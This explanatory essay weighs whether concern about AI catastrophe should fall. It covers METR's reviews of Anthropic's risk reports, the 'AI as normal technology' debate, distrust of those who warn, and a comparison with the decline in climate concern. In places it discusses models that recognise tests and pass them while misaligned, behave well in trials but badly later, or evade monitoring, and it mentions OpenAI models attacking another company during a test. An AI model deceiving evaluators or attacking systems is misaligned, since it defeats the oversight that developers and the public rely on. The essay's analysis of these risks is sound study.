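The LEAP panel's forecasts give an idea of how much a halt in AI progress should lower concern. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 6% because she thought rapid and slow progress equally likely should lower it to 2% if she became sure that progress would be slow. The reaction to GPT-5 showed that one disappointing model is not enough to make anyone sure of that.

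AI progress showed no sign of halting in late 2026. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two, and that AI help with coding caused about 80% of the acceleration. These figures are uncertain, and outsiders can't check them properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. But even researchers who doubt forecasts of explosive progress expect models to keep improving quickly.

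The evidence on safety is more mixed. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from the models it had in mid-July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, as low, up from very low in February. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right.

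The reviewers agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. This is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about later ones, since companies are trying to make models more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

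The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They could still have missed problems that the internal report left out, or safeguards that it described poorly.

A later METR review covered a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research beyond what people can manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

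Passing a safety test is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably fail it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned, and that a safe model passes the test 95% of the time. A pass lowers the 10% only to 8.6% if a misaligned model would recognise the test and pass 80% of the time, but to 1.2% if it would pass just 10% of the time.

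To justify a large fall in concern, researchers would have to show that their tests catch models that are trying to hide something. They would also have to correctly predict, several times in a row, how a stronger model will behave before they build it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points to a deeper disagreement about how hard safety is. He writes that if it mainly takes care and competent operations, Anthropic's remaining problems look fixable, but if the technical problem is much harder than that, the outlook is grim for every company.

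### AI as a normal technology

The best-developed argument for being less worried today is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They also accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable.

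Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system gains power when people put it in charge of something, not from capability alone, and that organisations do this slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades of gradually harder trials. Factory owners took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because they first had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take decades too, however fast the underlying methods improve.

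That would leave time to find dangerous faults. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted a similar system with something important.

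An AI might instead behave well in trials and badly later. They regard such deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem, and think developers have an advantage because they can inspect the system's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. They would limit the damage from any deception that goes undetected by giving each system as little access as it needs, monitoring it, and stopping it automatically if it crosses set limits.

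Narayanan and Kapoor's other main objection is to the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but nobody has a comparable record or model for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk from misalignment "speculative", meaning that it might really be zero and that research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements all but ruled out an impact.

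Estimates of AI risk could fall from 10% to nearly zero, and the fall could be justified. A researcher's 10% may mean that she thinks a theory has a one in ten chance of being true, and that catastrophe is almost certain if it is. Strong evidence against the theory should then remove almost all of her concern, so a steep fall would not by itself show that people had been copying one another. Strong evidence for the theory would sharply raise her estimate.

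### Replies, and how the argument has changed

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful. Hospitals took years to approve specialised prediction software, but 76% of doctors in one survey were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The most important adopters for the danger the group fears are the AI companies themselves, which immediately use their newest models for AI research and face few rules.

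The group agrees that monitoring and limited access are useful while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they would work against far more capable AI. It compares them to a good password, which protects people from ordinary criminals but not from a determined national intelligence agency.

The AI Futures Project also rejects the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had called nuclear war a non-speculative risk, but forecasters disagree widely about that too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The group also cites early 2020, when some people dismissed the coronavirus because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions, and the proof came too late. It acknowledges that it chose an example in which the worriers were right, and mentions the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910. It argues only that great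 uncertainty about a danger does not justify acting as if the danger did not exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour defences that would help whether or not the most pessimistic theories about AI are true, such as better cybersecurity, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They mainly oppose measures that would be harmful if AI is a normal technology, especially limits on who may build powerful models, which they think would concentrate power. Their argument gives governments less reason to design policy around catastrophe, but it is compatible with a fair amount of preparation.

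Another reply, *ai is not normal technology*, objects that gradual early effects do not show that AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies. It also disputes the essay's prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. That prediction can be tested, and if AI clearly surpassed the best human teams at both tasks, one reason to think people will stay in control would be gone.

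In the July incident, OpenAI's models attacked another company during a test. This is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while companies develop it. But the victim detected and contained the intrusion, which supports the view that ordinary defences catch failures while the stakes are low.

The two researchers have always said that their view does not depend on AI progress being slow. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that being disappointed by GPT-5 was not a good reason to agree with them. They have since become more explicit about what would change their minds. In a July 2026 lecture to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which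 AI systems take over building better AI systems.

Narayanan does not think this is close. When Anthropic published a chart in September showing how much of its research work AI was leading, he replied that handing tasks to AI is a long way from automating a whole process, and further still from an intelligence explosion. He wrote that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. He expects people to remain responsible for the work between tasks, which is hard to specify, and considers this bottleneck essential for keeping control. He added that this arrangement can break down with full recursive self-improvement, so regulators should pay more attention to it than to computing thresholds.

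*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes their first attempts to measure how close AI is to running its own research. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, which expert reviewers firmly rejected. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve. They think AI is advancing much faster on tasks where success is easy to check than on open-ended ones, so ordinary benchmarks would exaggerate how close AI is to doing research on its own.

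The case for less concern depends on whether AI research still needs human judgement at many points, which people can observe. As long as it does, someone who accepts the argument has good reason to be calmer than Hinton or Hubinger, but they should become more worried if that changes. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work is some evidence of such a change, though Narayanan also expects research to speed up while people still direct it.

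### Distrust of the people who warn

Concern could also fall if people stop trusting those who express it. Two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Salvaggio presented METR's estimate of faster progress alongside the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was hoping for. He also described METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors. Many people were similarly suspicious of the September warnings, which they took for marketing.

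A warning is evidence of danger only if the person would have been less likely to give it had the danger been small. Suppose an executive has an 80% chance of warning the public whether the danger is large or small, because the warning makes his product sound powerful. His warning is then not evidence of danger, and a listener who raised her estimate of the danger because of it should return to her earlier one. She has no reason to go lower, because his financial motive to exaggerate is not evidence that the danger is small.

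The discount also applies only to claims that rest on someone's word. Even someone who distrusts every executive can count the July incident as evidence, because OpenAI's disclosure embarrassed the company and Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. METR's reviews fall in between. Anthropic could redact them, which is a fair reason for caution, but the criticisms that remained are hard to dismiss as advertising.

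Distrust of AI companies would mostly affect public worry and how much attention the issue gets in policy. It might also lower the concern researchers express, if they kept quiet for fear of sounding like salespeople. But it could just as easily raise public worry, because someone who thinks AI companies are dishonest may also doubt that they are careful.

Party politics could do more to reverse the concern. If one American party made preventing AI catastrophe its cause, many of the other party's voters might reject the idea without looking at the evidence. Experts have already formed camps, and Narayanan and Kapoor trace the sceptical camp to the fight over SB 1047. In late 2026, politicians were not yet clearly divided by party. Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders had both expressed alarm, and the FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties, although Democratic voters were somewhat more worried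 than Republican voters.

### What happened to concern about climate change

American concern about climate change has fallen like this before. In Gallup's annual March polls, the share of people who personally worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming fell by 15 percentage points in three years and took until 2017 to recover.

| Year | Worried a great deal or a fair amount |
|---|---|
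| 2008 | 66% |
| 2009 | 60% |
| 2010 | 52% |
| 2011 | 51% |
| 2013 | 58% |
| 2015 | 55% |
| 2016 | 64% |
| 2017 | 66% |

The Pew Research Center found a similar drop in the share of Americans who said there was solid evidence that the Earth was warming, from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009. By late 2012 the share had risen to 67%.

Scientists did not change their minds in the same way. In a survey that Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published in 2009, 82% of earth scientists said that human activity was a significant cause of rising temperatures, as did 75 of the 77 who specialised in climate and published on it most actively. Ten years later, Krista Myers and colleagues asked earth scientists a slightly different question, and 91% attributed the warming mostly to people.

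The release of hacked emails between climate scientists in November 2009 can't have started the fall, because Pew had measured most of its drop several weeks earlier. The emails, which critics cited as proof of misconduct, were a popular explanation for the fall and may have deepened it in 2010.

Researchers have mainly debated whether to blame the recession or politicians for the fall in concern about the climate. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal argued in 2012 that the recession was to blame. They found in decades of American polls, and in European ones, that people cared less about the climate when jobs were scarce. They thought party conflict, media coverage and the weather could not explain such a sudden fall, and predicted that concern would recover when the labour market did.

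Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, also writing in 2012, combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly index of concern about climate change. They found that the economy and cues from political leaders, such as statements and votes in Congress, both affected concern. Media coverage did too, though it largely followed the politicians and the economy. Extreme weather had no measurable effect, and publicising the science had only a small one.

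Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz had better data for separating the effects of hardship and political cues, because they could compare the same people's answers from 2008 and 2011. If hardship had caused the fall in concern, concern should have fallen more among people who lost income or lived where unemployment had risen most. They found little sign of this and thought political cues were the more likely cause. Their test is less able to rule out that the recession distracted everybody equally, whether or not they lost a job.

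The timing of the recovery in concern doesn't fit a purely economic explanation very well either. American unemployment fell from nearly 8% in early 2013 to about 5.5% in early 2015, yet concern slipped from 58% to 55%. It then rose nine points in a single year. The economy probably contributed to the original fall in concern, but something else, most plausibly politics and news coverage, must have influenced when people started worrying again.

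None of these researchers found that reassuring new science had caused the fall, so it was an unwinding of public worry by the definition used here. The fall was temporary, but Congress failed to pass a climate law before worry recovered. The House passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions in June 2009, and the Senate abandoned the effort in July 2010, near the low point in the polls. The fall in worry was not the only obstacle, since industry and senators from coal and oil states strongly opposed the bill. Congress did not pass a major climate law until 2022. A similar dip in worry about AI could stop a law from passing, even if worry later returned.

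The comparison has limits. A recession might make people less worried about AI, as it did with climate change, or more worried if they blamed AI for job losses. The evidence about AI also changes within months, whereas the case for human-caused warming was already strong in 2008 and grew steadily stronger. Quick changes in concern are therefore more likely to be justified for AI than they were for climate change.

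The biggest difference from climate change is how far the experts agree. Climate scientists overwhelmingly accepted that people were warming the planet, so journalists and politicians had a fairly stable scientific view to return to once the recession and the party battles had eased. AI researchers have no such consensus on catastrophe, and their estimates of its probability range from near zero to well over half. A politician who wants to dismiss the risk can quote Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, whereas expert support for dismissing climate change was much harder to find in 2010.
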